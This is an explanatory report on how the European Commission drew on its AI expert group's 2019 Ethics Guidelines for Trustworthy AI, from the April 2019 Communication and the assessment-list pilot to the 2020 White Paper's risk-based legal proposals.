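# How the European Commission used its AI expert group's work, 2019–2020

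## What did the expert group give the Commission?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was an independent panel of 52 people that the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, set up in June 2018 to advise it on artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known product is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of 8 April 2019, a voluntary code for organisations that build or use AI systems. The Commission was not obliged to endorse or use the guidelines, but it welcomed them in a policy statement the same day and drew on them in February 2020 for a White Paper that proposed legal requirements for some uses of AI.

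### The strategy and the mandate

In October 2017 the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet, asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. The Commission responded on 25 April 2018 with *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), a strategy with three aims. The first was to build up the EU's technological and industrial capacity and get companies and public bodies to use AI. The second was to prepare for social and economic change, mainly through education, training and help for people moving between jobs. The third was an "appropriate ethical and legal framework" in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

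Much of the strategy is about investment. The Commission estimated private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, and set a target of at least €20 billion in public and private investment by the end of 2020. Ethics guidelines were part of the strategy's third aim, along with planned guidance on product liability.

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is the fullest account of how the group worked. Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission and writes in her own name, though at several points she is plainly defending the exercise. The Commission asked the group for two documents. The ethics guidelines were to set out what practitioners, meaning anyone who develops, deploys or professionally uses AI, should do beyond obeying the law. The policy and investment recommendations,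 which followed in June 2019, were for the EU institutions and member states. The group could use the recommendations to say whether Europe needed new law, so the guidelines intentionally do not discuss legislation.

By 2018, several governments and private bodies had already published ethical principles for AI. Smuha gives two reasons for adding another set: a company operating across the single market could not tell which to follow, and most were too abstract to act on. The Commission asked the expert group for guidance that an engineer could use.

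Because of that request, the Commission chose academics in ethics, philosophy, law, computer science and engineering; civil society representatives from consumer organisations, other non-governmental organisations and trade unions; and people from companies in different industries. It included companies because it reasoned that they would have to carry out a voluntary code. The 52 members came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. The group was very large by the Commission's standards, since a comparable panel on digital change in the labour market had nine members. It had nine months to finish the guidelines.

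The expert group's rules of procedure called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Nobody did, although the first page of the guidelines carries a notice that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them. Smuha takes the consensus rule as proof that no single interest could impose its views on the others. That seems right, but the rule also favours wording that nobody strongly objects to.

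### From draft to final text

The High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December 2018 and opened it to comment for six weeks through the European AI Alliance, an online forum anyone could join. According to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), 511 organisations, companies, research institutes, individuals and others responded. The group met representatives of the member states in October 2018 and again on 22 January 2019, when the representatives gave their views on the draft. It held its last meeting before adoption on 18 and 19 March, delivered the text to the Commission that month, and published it on 8 April.

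The group changed the draft considerably in those three months. The draft had divided trustworthy AI into two components, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that combined fundamental rights, existing regulation and moral principles. Many commenters objected that this blurred law and ethics, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to head off binding rules. Smuha recounts that the group asked a small legal task force to review the text, which led to three components, with compliance with the law as a separate one. The group also restated that the guidelines were no substitute for present or future regulation. Other critics objected that the guidelines were voluntary. Smuha answers that this complaint was "wrongly addressed", since the Commission had specified non-binding guidelines and expert groups have no power to issue binding ones.

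Commenters also asked what to do when principles conflict, for example when a more accurate system would need more personal data. The group added a section on trade-offs, in which it wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off, and that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The group also removed the draft's references to trustworthy AI "made in Europe", because respondents thought the framework should cover every system used in Europe, wherever its makers were based.

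### What the guidelines contain

The text gives a general account of what makes AI trustworthy, with three chapters that move from the abstract to the concrete. The European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the three components in their final form. Trustworthy AI is lawful (it complies with all applicable laws), ethical (it respects ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and with regard to its social environment. All three have to be present, since a legal and well-meant system may still hurt people if it works badly.

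The first chapter derives four ethical principles from fundamental rights. Respect for human autonomy means that people dealing with an AI system keep control over their own decisions. Prevention of harm covers physical, psychological, financial and social harm, with particular care for vulnerable groups. Fairness requires freedom from bias, a reasonable spread of benefits and burdens, and some means of redress. Explicability means that people can understand and audit a system and know what its makers intend it to do. The group took this term from an earlier academic project called AI4People. The draft also included beneficence, or "do good", which the group removed after what Smuha describes as one of its most heated arguments. She says opinions in that argument often did not divide by type of member.

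The second chapter turns the principles into seven key requirements, which later Commission documents refer to again and again. In outline, going by the summary that the European Commission gave on the day of publication:

1. Human agency and oversight: systems should help people make better-informed choices, and humans should be able to monitor, steer or override them to a degree that suits the use.
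2. Technical robustness and safety: systems should withstand errors and attacks, give accurate and reproducible results, and have a fall-back plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: people should have full control over their own data, and developers should check the quality and integrity of the data they use and restrict access to it.
4. Transparency: developers should keep records of data and decisions, explain those decisions as far as possible, and make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system.
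5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should deal with bias from the start, design for people with disabilities, and consult those whom a system may affect.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers and users should consider effects on the environment, on social life and on democratic processes such as elections.
7. Accountability: auditors should be able to examine a system, its operators should assess and document possible harm, and people who suffer unjust harm should have a way to obtain redress.

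The final version merged eight of the draft's ten requirements into four: human oversight with human autonomy, robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, and "design for all" with non-discrimination. It kept transparency and accountability as they were and added a seventh requirement, societal and environmental well-being. The draft had dealt with the environment only in its discussion of principles.

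The requirements apply to every AI system, but more strictly to some than to others. The Commission says, for example, that a program which recommends the wrong book needs less supervision than one which misdiagnoses cancer. The group's draft had similarly compared recommending songs with recommending medical treatment. Neither text has a rule for sorting systems by how dangerous they are, and the guidelines leave the matter to context, which a legislator would find harder to do.

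The third chapter is the assessment list, a checklist of practical questions under each requirement. One question is whether the developer has provided a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. The group warned in its draft that such a list would never be complete and that trustworthiness "is not about ticking boxes". It had meant to try the list on a few use cases before publication but ran out of time, so it proposed a public trial, which led to a revised list in July 2020.

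### The uses that worried the group most

One passage of the guidelines deals with particular uses of AI. In the draft by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, it came at the end of the first chapter, under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". It listed five items, with a note that members had not agreed on how far these were concerns.

The group addressed identification without consent, including face recognition. It wrote that where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly warranted the technology, the default assumption should be that people had not consented. On covert AI systems, it held that people must always know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. It saw mass scoring of citizens by public authorities as a danger to freedom and autonomy, and for more limited scoring it asked for a transparent procedure and ideally a right to opt out. It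 sided with a European Parliament resolution calling for a common, legally binding position on lethal autonomous weapons. Last, it listed longer-term possibilities: artificial consciousness, machines that act on their own moral judgements, and unsupervised, self-improving artificial general intelligence (AI able to learn any intellectual task that a human can).

In the final version, the group moved the passage from the chapter on principles to a closing section, after a list of AI's beneficial opportunities. It changed the heading from "Identification without consent" to "Identifying and tracking individuals with AI", which names a practice rather than a wrong. The group made a larger change on scoring. In the draft's survey of fundamental rights, it had written that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". It removed that sentence from the final text and accepted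 scoring where there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair.

The group cut back the longer-term concerns most. It called them hypothetical and moved the named examples to a footnote, adding that many people consider them unrealistic. According to Smuha, members argued about this until the last hour of the last meeting. They broadly accepted that long-term risks deserve study but could not agree on whether these were such risks.

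The group did not ask in either version for a ban on any civilian use of AI. The passage lists things to be careful about, and the edits made it milder. It still matters because remote identification of people in public places later became one of the most contested subjects in the Commission's own plans.

### How the group defined AI

Regulating AI requires defining it, and the expert group had an existing definition to improve on. In its 2018 strategy, the European Commission had described AI as systems that show intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting, with some degree of autonomy, to achieve specific goals. This description leaves much of the concept unexplained because it defines artificial intelligence in terms of "intelligent behaviour".

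The group put a short definition of AI in the glossary of its draft and published a longer one the same day in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *A definition of AI* (2018). The paper described AI as human-designed systems that are given a complex goal and act in the physical or digital world by perceiving their surroundings, interpreting the data they collect, reasoning about what the data show, and choosing the best action for reaching the goal. Some can also adapt by observing the effects of their earlier actions. The group counted machine learning, machine reasoning and robotics as branches of the field. The European Commission's page for *A definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the paper as expanding the Commission's own definition to prevent misunderstandings and give non-experts a common basis for discussion.

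The group refined the Commission's definition of AI mostly by replacing "intelligent" with a sequence of operations that can be checked for in an actual system. It also stated that humans design these systems and left out the phrase about autonomy. In the April 2019 version, it added that AI systems are software, possibly with hardware, and that they may follow symbolic rules or learn a numerical model from data. The definition is still so broad that a fairly ordinary program for planning delivery routes would arguably meet it, which does no harm in a voluntary code but could in a law.

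### What the Commission was free to do with it

The Commission had around 700 active expert groups at the time. These groups only advise, so the Commission could legally adopt the AI group's guidelines, rewrite them or shelve them. The group's draft carried the usual notice that its contents were the group's sole responsibility and did not state an official Commission position, although Commission staff had helped to prepare it.

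The Commission could act on the expert group's work through several kinds of document. A Communication is a policy statement that tells the other EU institutions and the public what the Commission thinks and intends. A White Paper is a step closer to law. It sets out options for action in some field, often with a preference among them, and invites comments before the Commission drafts a bill. Neither document is binding. A legislative proposal is the bill itself. The Commission sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where ministers of the member states sit. Both can amend the bill, and it becomes law only when both have adopted it.

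Even a Communication needs the agreement of the whole college of commissioners, their private offices and the Commission's departments, including those with no direct stake in the subject. Smuha notes that this can be slow and that expert groups' reports rarely become the subject of a Communication. In this case agreement took a few weeks. She attributes the speed to the group's mixed membership, because the group had already aired many of the disagreements the departments would otherwise have had. The Commission also had a practical motive, because it was about to face questions about the standing of guidelines it had commissioned but not written.

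## What did the Commission endorse in April 2019?

In its Communication of 8 April 2019, the European Commission "welcomes" the expert group's work and considers it "valuable input for its policy-making". It "supports" the seven key requirements and "encourages" companies, public bodies and other stakeholders to apply them and to test the assessment list. It also invites them to comment on whether the list needs changing.

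The Commission can fairly be said to have endorsed the seven requirements, but it welcomed the guidelines as a whole only as input, which committed it to little more than reading them. Its support for the requirements was a political position that it would have found awkward to contradict in a later bill. That support covered "the following key requirements", which are the Commission's own summaries of a paragraph or two each, rather than the group's longer text.

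The Commission wrote that the guidelines were non-binding and created no new legal obligations, though many EU rules on safety, privacy and the environment already reflected one or more of the requirements. Ignoring the guidelines therefore carried no penalty in itself, but a company that did so could still break one of these existing rules. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gave people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

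### What the Commission left out

The Commission kept the names and order of the seven requirements. Its summary of human oversight is fairly detailed and distinguishes three roles. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A human on the loop can intervene in the design and monitors the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's wider effects and can decide not to use it. The Commission wanted more testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight.

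Other parts of the Commission's summary are less detailed than the original guidelines. *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019), a brief for the German think tank cep, describes both documents. In the guidelines, the group wanted developers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it, and users to be able to ask to deal with a human where those rights required it. The Commission asked for impact assessments in general terms. It left the option of a human out of its summary of transparency, although it mentions in a footnote that the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

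A more serious omission was the group's instruction to developers not to go ahead when requirements conflict and no acceptable trade-off exists. The Commission wrote only that trade-offs are often unavoidable and that developers should deal with them in a "rational and methodological manner" and account for them.

The Commission also did not list the group's four ethical principles. It mentioned that trustworthy AI should fulfil "ethical principles" and then turned to the requirements. These cover much of the substance of the principles, including autonomy, harm, fairness and explanation, but the Communication does not explain how the group derived the requirements.

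The Commission also did not reproduce the group's list of especially worrying uses. It addressed one of them in its summary of transparency, which includes the rule that users should know when they are dealing with an AI system. It did not mention scoring citizens or identifying people by their faces. It did not name autonomous weapons either, and touched on military AI only in footnotes, where it promised ethical guidance for evaluating defence research proposals and mentioned talks at the United Nations on "complex security challenges".

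The Commission gave no reason for these omissions. Smuha observes that some of AI's ethical issues touch on powers that traditionally belong to the member states, which may be part of the explanation. The Commission took no position in April 2019 on the uses the group had found hardest to agree about.

### The impact-based approach

The Commission wanted organisations to apply the requirements according to context, "taking an impact-based approach". It contrasted an unsuitable book recommendation with a missed cancer. Both programs might use similar statistical methods, and both will sometimes be wrong, but a bad recommendation wastes a few hours of a reader's time, while a patient with an undetected cancer may die.

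The approach is sensible, but the example covers only the two ends of the scale. It offers little help with a program that sifts job applications or decides who gets a loan, and the Commission did not explain who should judge the impact. In a voluntary scheme, that will usually be the developer. Gasparotti and Hoffmann agreed that an AI-controlled nuclear reactor and a music recommender should not have to meet the same safety standard, but objected that the group had set no standard at all, which encourages companies to play down their products' risks.

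They had the same difficulty with other requirements. For example, the assessment list includes job losses as a risk to society. They asked whether a program that interviews applicants more fairly than people do, but puts some human resources managers out of work, improves or harms "societal well-being". They concluded that the guidelines were a useful first step but "too general and vague to be implemented directly", and wanted more concrete examples.

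### Trust as a selling point

The European Commission gave two practical reasons for caring about ethics, besides the importance of fundamental rights in themselves. It argued that citizens would be reluctant to accept or use AI if companies applied it without thinking about biased data, tampering or mistakes. It also argued that a "brand" of trustworthy AI could build on Europe's reputation for safe, high-quality products and give European companies an advantage over foreign rivals. The Commission called ethical AI a "win-win proposition", but offered no evidence that buyers would pay more for it or choose it over a cheaper or better-performing product.

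Such a brand is worth more if other countries recognise the standard behind it. The Commission planned to look for common ground with the draft guidelines of "like-minded" countries such as Japan, Canada and Singapore, to let foreign companies join the trial of the assessment list, and to promote its approach in the G7, the G20 and international standards bodies.

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published AI principles that 42 countries adopted. In June the G20, which includes China and Russia, supported principles drawn from them. Smuha takes the overlap with the guidelines as confirmation that the expert group's framework was sound. This confirmation is weak because, as she notes, several members of the group also sat on the OECD's panel, as did the Commission. She adds that the OECD principles are fairly abstract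 and do not explain what following them would require.

### The trial of the assessment list

The Communication's main practical step was the trial the group had proposed, which the Commission called a "piloting phase". It opened on 26 June 2019, at the first assembly of the European AI Alliance, and closed on 1 December.

According to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, people could take part in the pilot by registering and filling in an online survey, sharing good practice through the AI Alliance, or volunteering their organisation for an in-depth interview. DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* adds that technical and non-technical respondents had separate questionnaires, and that the group held fifty interviews with selected companies. More than 350 stakeholders took part, fewer than the 511 who had commented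 on the draft guidelines, though trying out a checklist takes more work than commenting on a text.

The trial suited the Commission's aim of finding out whether the guidance was workable. Participants could report which questions were unclear or did not fit their sector, and the Commission says the feedback showed where the checklist still needed tailoring. The trial could not show whether the checklist made AI systems safer or fairer, which would have required comparing systems whose makers had used it with systems whose makers had not.

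The group presented the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), on 17 July 2020, as a document and a prototype web tool. The list kept the seven requirements and remained a voluntary self-assessment. An organisation answers questions about its own system and gets advice on what to improve, according to a Commission statement carried in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, called it a "practical guide". The Commission had drawn on the trial's results for its White Paper five months earlier.

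In April 2019 the Commission wrote that the group would "review and update the guidelines" at the beginning of 2020, not only the assessment list, and that the Commission would then propose any next steps. By August 2019, Smuha was describing the expected result only as a revised assessment list, although she also called the guidelines a "living document". The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) still gave the April 2019 guidelines as its basis and mentioned no newer text. The group therefore seems to have revised the assessment list but not the guidelines.

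### The charge of ethics washing

Within a day of publication, Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group and professor of philosophy at the University of Mainz, attacked the guidelines in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", though he also thought them the best text on the subject in the world. He accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time", distract the public and delay effective regulation. Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on proposed wording that the group did not use, quoted that passage and agreed with it in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

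Ben Wagner had already raised this suspicion in a 2018 essay on ethics as an escape from regulation, which used the Commission's plan for the guidelines as an example. Metzinger could add an account of what had happened inside the group.

Metzinger, a member of the expert group, described the drafting to two German journalists, Klöver and Fanta. They report in *No red lines* that the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After holding workshops, the two produced a list that included autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated face recognition and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger said industry members then pressed for the term to be removed, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" is in the final text. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer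 organisation BEUC, also a member, gave a similar account. She named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as a leading opponent of the term.

The group's make-up lends this some support. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations in industry's share, which brought it to 26, exactly half, and counted only four experts in ethics. The consensus rule, which Smuha cites as a safeguard, offered little protection here because industry could get a phrase removed just by continuing to object to it.

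Other parts of Metzinger's account are less convincing. He told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles, but the final text states that human dignity and certain other rights are absolute. Academics as well as industry wanted passages removed. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section on long-term risks stayed in. That fits Smuha's recollection that opinions on the most disputed points often did not divide by type of member.

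Metzinger also objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI". In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls it "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, and a dishonest company with reliable AI will just be dishonest more effectively. He thought the phrase was really about developing future markets. Smuha notes that the group had added a paragraph explaining that trustworthiness covers the people and processes around a system as well as the machine, which answers the logical objection. The Commission had said openly that it wanted a competitive brand, and Metzinger himself later viewed that idea more favourably. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European approach exactly right and said that ethically trustworthy technology might put Europe ahead again.

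The central charge, though, was delay, and Smuha replied to it in general terms in August 2019. She wrote that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was speeding up its review of several of them, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. In its policy recommendations, published in June, the same expert group had asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the group's "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office.

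This is a strong reply about the Commission's intentions, but it does not show that the ethics work caused no delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines, which suited the companies that wanted no new laws. Smuha herself praised the trial as an alternative to "rushing into a regulatory process". Still, the delay was short. The group delivered its recommendations on schedule in June 2019, and the Commission set out plans for binding rules in February 2020.

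Those plans did not satisfy Metzinger either. In April 2020 he and another member of the group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had prepared its White Paper without the group's direct input and had left members to read about it in the press. They described the group's few ethicists as "nothing but a fig leaf". They also complained that the Commission had left ethics out of its plans for a law, a year after Metzinger had warned that ethics was taking the place of law.

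## How did the 2020 White Paper turn ethics guidance into proposed law?

In her political guidelines of July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised to put forward AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. She took office on 1 December, and the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* 80 days later, on 19 February 2020. The White Paper was not a bill. In its introduction, the Commission described her promise as one of "a coordinated European approach" and left out the word "legislation".

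Even so, the Commission's plans had changed a lot in a few months. According to FERMA's *The Ethics Guidelines*, a 2019 briefing from the federation of European risk managers, the Commission had intended to be cautious with regulation, work sector by sector, and base its approach mainly on the trial of the assessment list.

### The case for a law

The European Commission used the trial's results in its argument for legislation. It reported as a "key result" that existing law already reflected a number of the seven requirements, but that in many economic sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. This is the most direct link between the expert group's work and the proposed law, since three of the six types of legal requirement in the White Paper deal with these subjects. But the evidence is hard to judge, because participants had tried out a checklist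 rather than surveyed the law, and the Commission did not say which sectors it meant or how many participants had reported the gap.

The White Paper added its own analysis of the gaps in existing law. When an AI system is opaque, authorities and the people affected may be unable to prove that anyone broke a rule, for example on discrimination. EU product safety law covered software built into a product, but it was unclear whether it covered software sold separately, and the general safety rules did not apply to services. Those rules also dealt mainly with risks present at the time of sale, whereas an AI product may change later through updates or further learning. If someone other than the producer added the AI after the sale, it could be unclear who was responsible. The existing rules also did not explicitly address some dangers, such as cyberattacks on household appliances. The Commission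 concluded that a new law specifically on AI "may be needed", in addition to changes to existing laws.

The Commission's other main worry was that member states would act separately, so that a company selling across the single market might have to meet different rules in each country. It gave three examples: a German advisory body had called for a five-level system of regulation, Denmark had launched a prototype Data Ethics Seal, and Malta had introduced voluntary certification. None of these was a binding national law on AI, so the Commission was mainly trying to keep national rules from diverging rather than to reconcile existing ones.

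The White Paper covers regulation in one half and investment, research and skills in the other, which it calls the "ecosystem of excellence". The goal of this second part is to attract over €20 billion a year in public and private money over the following decade. Here too the White Paper draws on the expert group's work, suggesting that the assessment list be turned into a "curriculum" for training AI developers.

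### Where the risk-based approach came from

The guidelines had let context determine how strictly the requirements should apply. The High-Level Expert Group on AI went further in its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the guidelines. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary from a Dutch organisation whose founders worked on the text, lists a risk-based approach to new regulation among the main proposals. Under such an approach, rules become stricter as the potential harm becomes greater or more likely. For "specifically risky AI", the group wanted policymakers to follow the precautionary principle, which allows them to act against a serious threat before the evidence of harm is complete.

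The group also asked policymakers to review all existing EU laws relevant to AI and to consider a mandatory trustworthy AI assessment for systems that could significantly affect people's lives, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019). Such an assessment would have made part of the voluntary guidelines compulsory.

The group went further on prohibitions than it had in April. It asked for a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals, which the guidelines had accepted under conditions. It also wanted governments to refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance and from unjustified tracking or identification of people through biometric recognition, and to restrict the development of autonomous weapons. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes the group's warning that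 it would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels" for a state to try to secure society with a pervasive AI surveillance system.

The disputed term "red lines" also came back, as Hasselbalch (2019) notes in *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*. Recommendation 29.3 proposes a standing dialogue with affected stakeholders to define red lines and discuss possible bans on uses that might cause unacceptable harm. Hasselbalch, a member of the group, had not much minded the change of label to "critical concerns" as long as the concerns stayed in. She argued that they needed policy and regulation as well as ethics guidance.

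The Commission could find support in the recommendations for either a light law or a fairly strict one. The group also warned against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation" and preferred broad principles where technology changes quickly. The British trade association techUK, quoted in Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, did not welcome the call for new rules or its timing, and wanted the Commission to wait for the results of the trial. The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a representative in the group, applauded the proposed scoring ban in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, but thought the text as a whole put the rapid spread of AI ahead of precautions. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, objected that the group had hardly addressed who holds power over data and computing infrastructure.

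Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body advising the federal government, offered a more exact scheme in October 2019. It sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm:

1. Little or no potential for harm: no special rules.
2. Some potential for harm: duties such as transparency, with checks after the system is in use.
3. Regular or significant potential for harm: additional measures, such as approval before use.
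4. Serious potential for harm: further measures, such as continuous monitoring by the authorities.
5. Unacceptable potential for harm: a complete or partial ban.

The European Commission reduced the five levels to two, high-risk and everything else. The White Paper proposed no banned category, did not discuss mass scoring, and excluded military AI. Two levels are easier for a company to understand than five, but a system just above the high-risk threshold would face all the new requirements, while one just below it would face none.

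It is unclear how much the Commission's risk-based approach drew on either body's work. The Commission presented the approach as its own, saying it would keep rules proportionate and avoid placing a heavy burden on small companies. It mentioned the German model only as a sign of possible fragmentation. It had also been writing about an "impact-based approach" since April 2019, before the group or the Germans published their proposals.

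### Which systems would count as high-risk

The White Paper has something the guidelines lacked, a rule for sorting systems. The European Commission proposed two cumulative criteria, meaning that both must hold, and then allowed for exceptions. The test comes to this:

> High-risk = (risky sector AND risky use) OR named exception

A risky sector is one where significant risks are likely, given what people typically do in it. The future law would list all of these sectors, and the legislator would review the list from time to time. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts, social security and employment services. A risky use is one that is likely to cause significant risks within that sector. The Commission suggested judging this by whether the use has legal or similarly significant consequences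 for people, could injure or kill them or cause other significant damage, or has effects they cannot reasonably avoid.

The White Paper named two exceptions that would count as high-risk in any sector. The first was the use of AI in recruitment and in situations affecting workers' rights. The second was remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance technology.

The Commission gives the example of a hospital's appointment scheduler. It meets the first criterion because healthcare is a risky sector, but not the second, because a fault will normally cause little more than inconvenience. No exception applies, so the scheduler is not high-risk. That could change if the hospital also used it to decide which patients were urgent, since a mistake could then kill someone.

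A driverless car meets both criteria. It operates in transport, and an error in recognising an object on the road can kill someone. Existing vehicle law would still apply, and the new requirements would cover what it did not.

The Commission needed exceptions for uses such as recruitment. If a supermarket chain used AI to sift job applications, the software would probably fail the first criterion, however much it affected applicants, because retail is not among the example sectors. The exception for recruitment makes the software high-risk anyway. This settles one of the intermediate cases that the Commission had left open in April 2019.

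It is less clear whether software that refuses credit card applications is high-risk. A refusal may well affect the applicant significantly, which would satisfy the second criterion, but finance is not among the sectors the Commission named and neither exception covers lending. On the examples given, then, the software is not high-risk. The White Paper nevertheless uses this case in its section on human oversight, which concerns only high-risk systems. There, an AI system may reject a credit card application at once, provided a human can review the decision afterwards. The Commission may have expected the legislator to add finance to the list or to make a further exception for consumer rights, which the White Paper had left open, or it may have overlooked the inconsistency.

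The Commission defended its two criteria by saying they would provide legal certainty. A closed list of sectors helps provide it, but the exceptions reduce it. The Commission introduced them only "as an illustration" of cases that might arise, so a company outside the listed sectors could not be sure that its product would stay outside the law.

The scope of the law would also depend on the definition of AI. The Commission quoted the expert group's definition as a refinement of its own, but then described the main elements of AI simply as "data" and "algorithms". It left the legal definition for later, but required it to be both flexible and precise.

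### From seven requirements to six

The European Commission proposed six types of mandatory requirement for high-risk systems, "taking into account" the group's guidelines. The requirements cover training data, record-keeping, the provision of information, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote biometric identification. They only partly match the group's own seven requirements.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Closest match in the White Paper |
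|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy; training data that covers dangerous situations |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data; records; existing data protection law |
| Transparency | Records; information |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative training data; records of steps against bias |
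| Societal and environmental well-being | No direct match |
| Accountability | Records; otherwise enforcement and liability rules |

The White Paper's proposed requirements are more concrete than the Commission's 2019 summary of the guidelines. Developers would have to use data sets broad enough to cover the situations in which the system could be dangerous, and representative enough to reflect, for instance, gender and ethnicity. They would have to keep records of what the data was, how they chose it, and how they programmed, trained and tested the system, and in some cases keep the data sets themselves. Authorities could ask to see all this, with protection for trade secrets. A system would have to be accurate, or at least indicate correctly how accurate it is. It would also have to give reproducible results, cope with errors and resist manipulation.

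The Commission listed four forms of human oversight and said there could be others. A person might approve each decision before it takes effect, as with a refusal of social security benefits, or review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card application. A person might also monitor the system in operation and be able to stop it, or the designers might build in limits, such as making a driverless car stop when visibility is poor. The first three forms resemble what the expert group called human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. None of the four matches the group's broader idea of human-in-command, in which a person can decide not to use a system at all.

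The White Paper narrowed some of the guidance. The group had wanted people always to know when they were dealing with a machine. The White Paper included this under "information", but exempted cases where it is obvious. The six types of requirement would also apply only to high-risk systems, so on a literal reading, a company using an ordinary customer service chatbot would have no new duty to tell customers they are talking to a machine.

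The White Paper weakened the group's guidance on environmental well-being the most. The Commission wrote in the introduction that the environmental impact of AI needs due consideration throughout a system's life and supply chain, including the resources used to train algorithms, but it proposed no legal requirement on the subject. It suggested that the Coordinated Plan, a programme of joint action with the member states, "could" address societal and environmental well-being, and promised to consider ways of encouraging greener AI. A developer could therefore satisfy every proposed requirement without measuring how much electricity the system consumes. The Commission also did not turn the group's concern for social life and democratic processes into a separate requirement.

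Under the guidelines, developers were to consult the people a system might affect. The White Paper changed what participation meant, proposing instead to consult consumer organisations, trade unions, employers, researchers and others about the legal framework and how it develops. A union could comment on the rules for recruitment software, but the company building the software would have no new duty to consult job applicants about it.

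The White Paper treated accountability mostly as a matter of enforcement. The group wanted systems that auditors could examine, and the Commission proposed records, official inspections and independent testing centres. The group also wanted redress for people who suffer unjust harm. The Commission wrote that they should have effective access to the courts and left the details to an accompanying report on safety and liability. Someone hurt by a driverless car, for example, may have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is hard when the evidence lies inside a complex program. The Commission asked whether national law should ease that burden of proof. According to Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a summary for the legal journal eucrim, the Commission saw no need to rewrite the liability rules completely.

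### Checks, duties and the voluntary label

The assessment list relied on organisations to examine themselves, but for high-risk systems the European Commission wanted an "objective, prior conformity assessment", a check before a product reaches the market. The EU already required such checks for many products. The Commission wanted to add the AI requirements to existing procedures where it could and create similar ones elsewhere. Assessors could test, inspect or certify a system, and examine its algorithms and the data used to develop it. Member states could entrust the work to notified bodies, organisations they designate to assess products.

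A developer whose system failed its assessment would have to fix the problem, such as by retraining the system in the EU on suitable data. A system that kept learning after sale might need several assessments over its lifetime. The Commission accepted that a prior check would not suit every requirement. For example, an assessor cannot easily check in advance whether a company will give its customers clear information. National authorities would therefore also monitor systems already in use.

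Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. Usually, the developer would be responsible for the training data, and the person or organisation using the system (the deployer) for risks that arise in use. A hospital, for example, could not easily correct a flaw in how a supplier had trained a diagnostic program, but it could make sure a doctor reviewed the results. The Commission dealt separately with who should compensate a victim. The rules would apply to any company offering AI products or services in the EU, wherever it was based.

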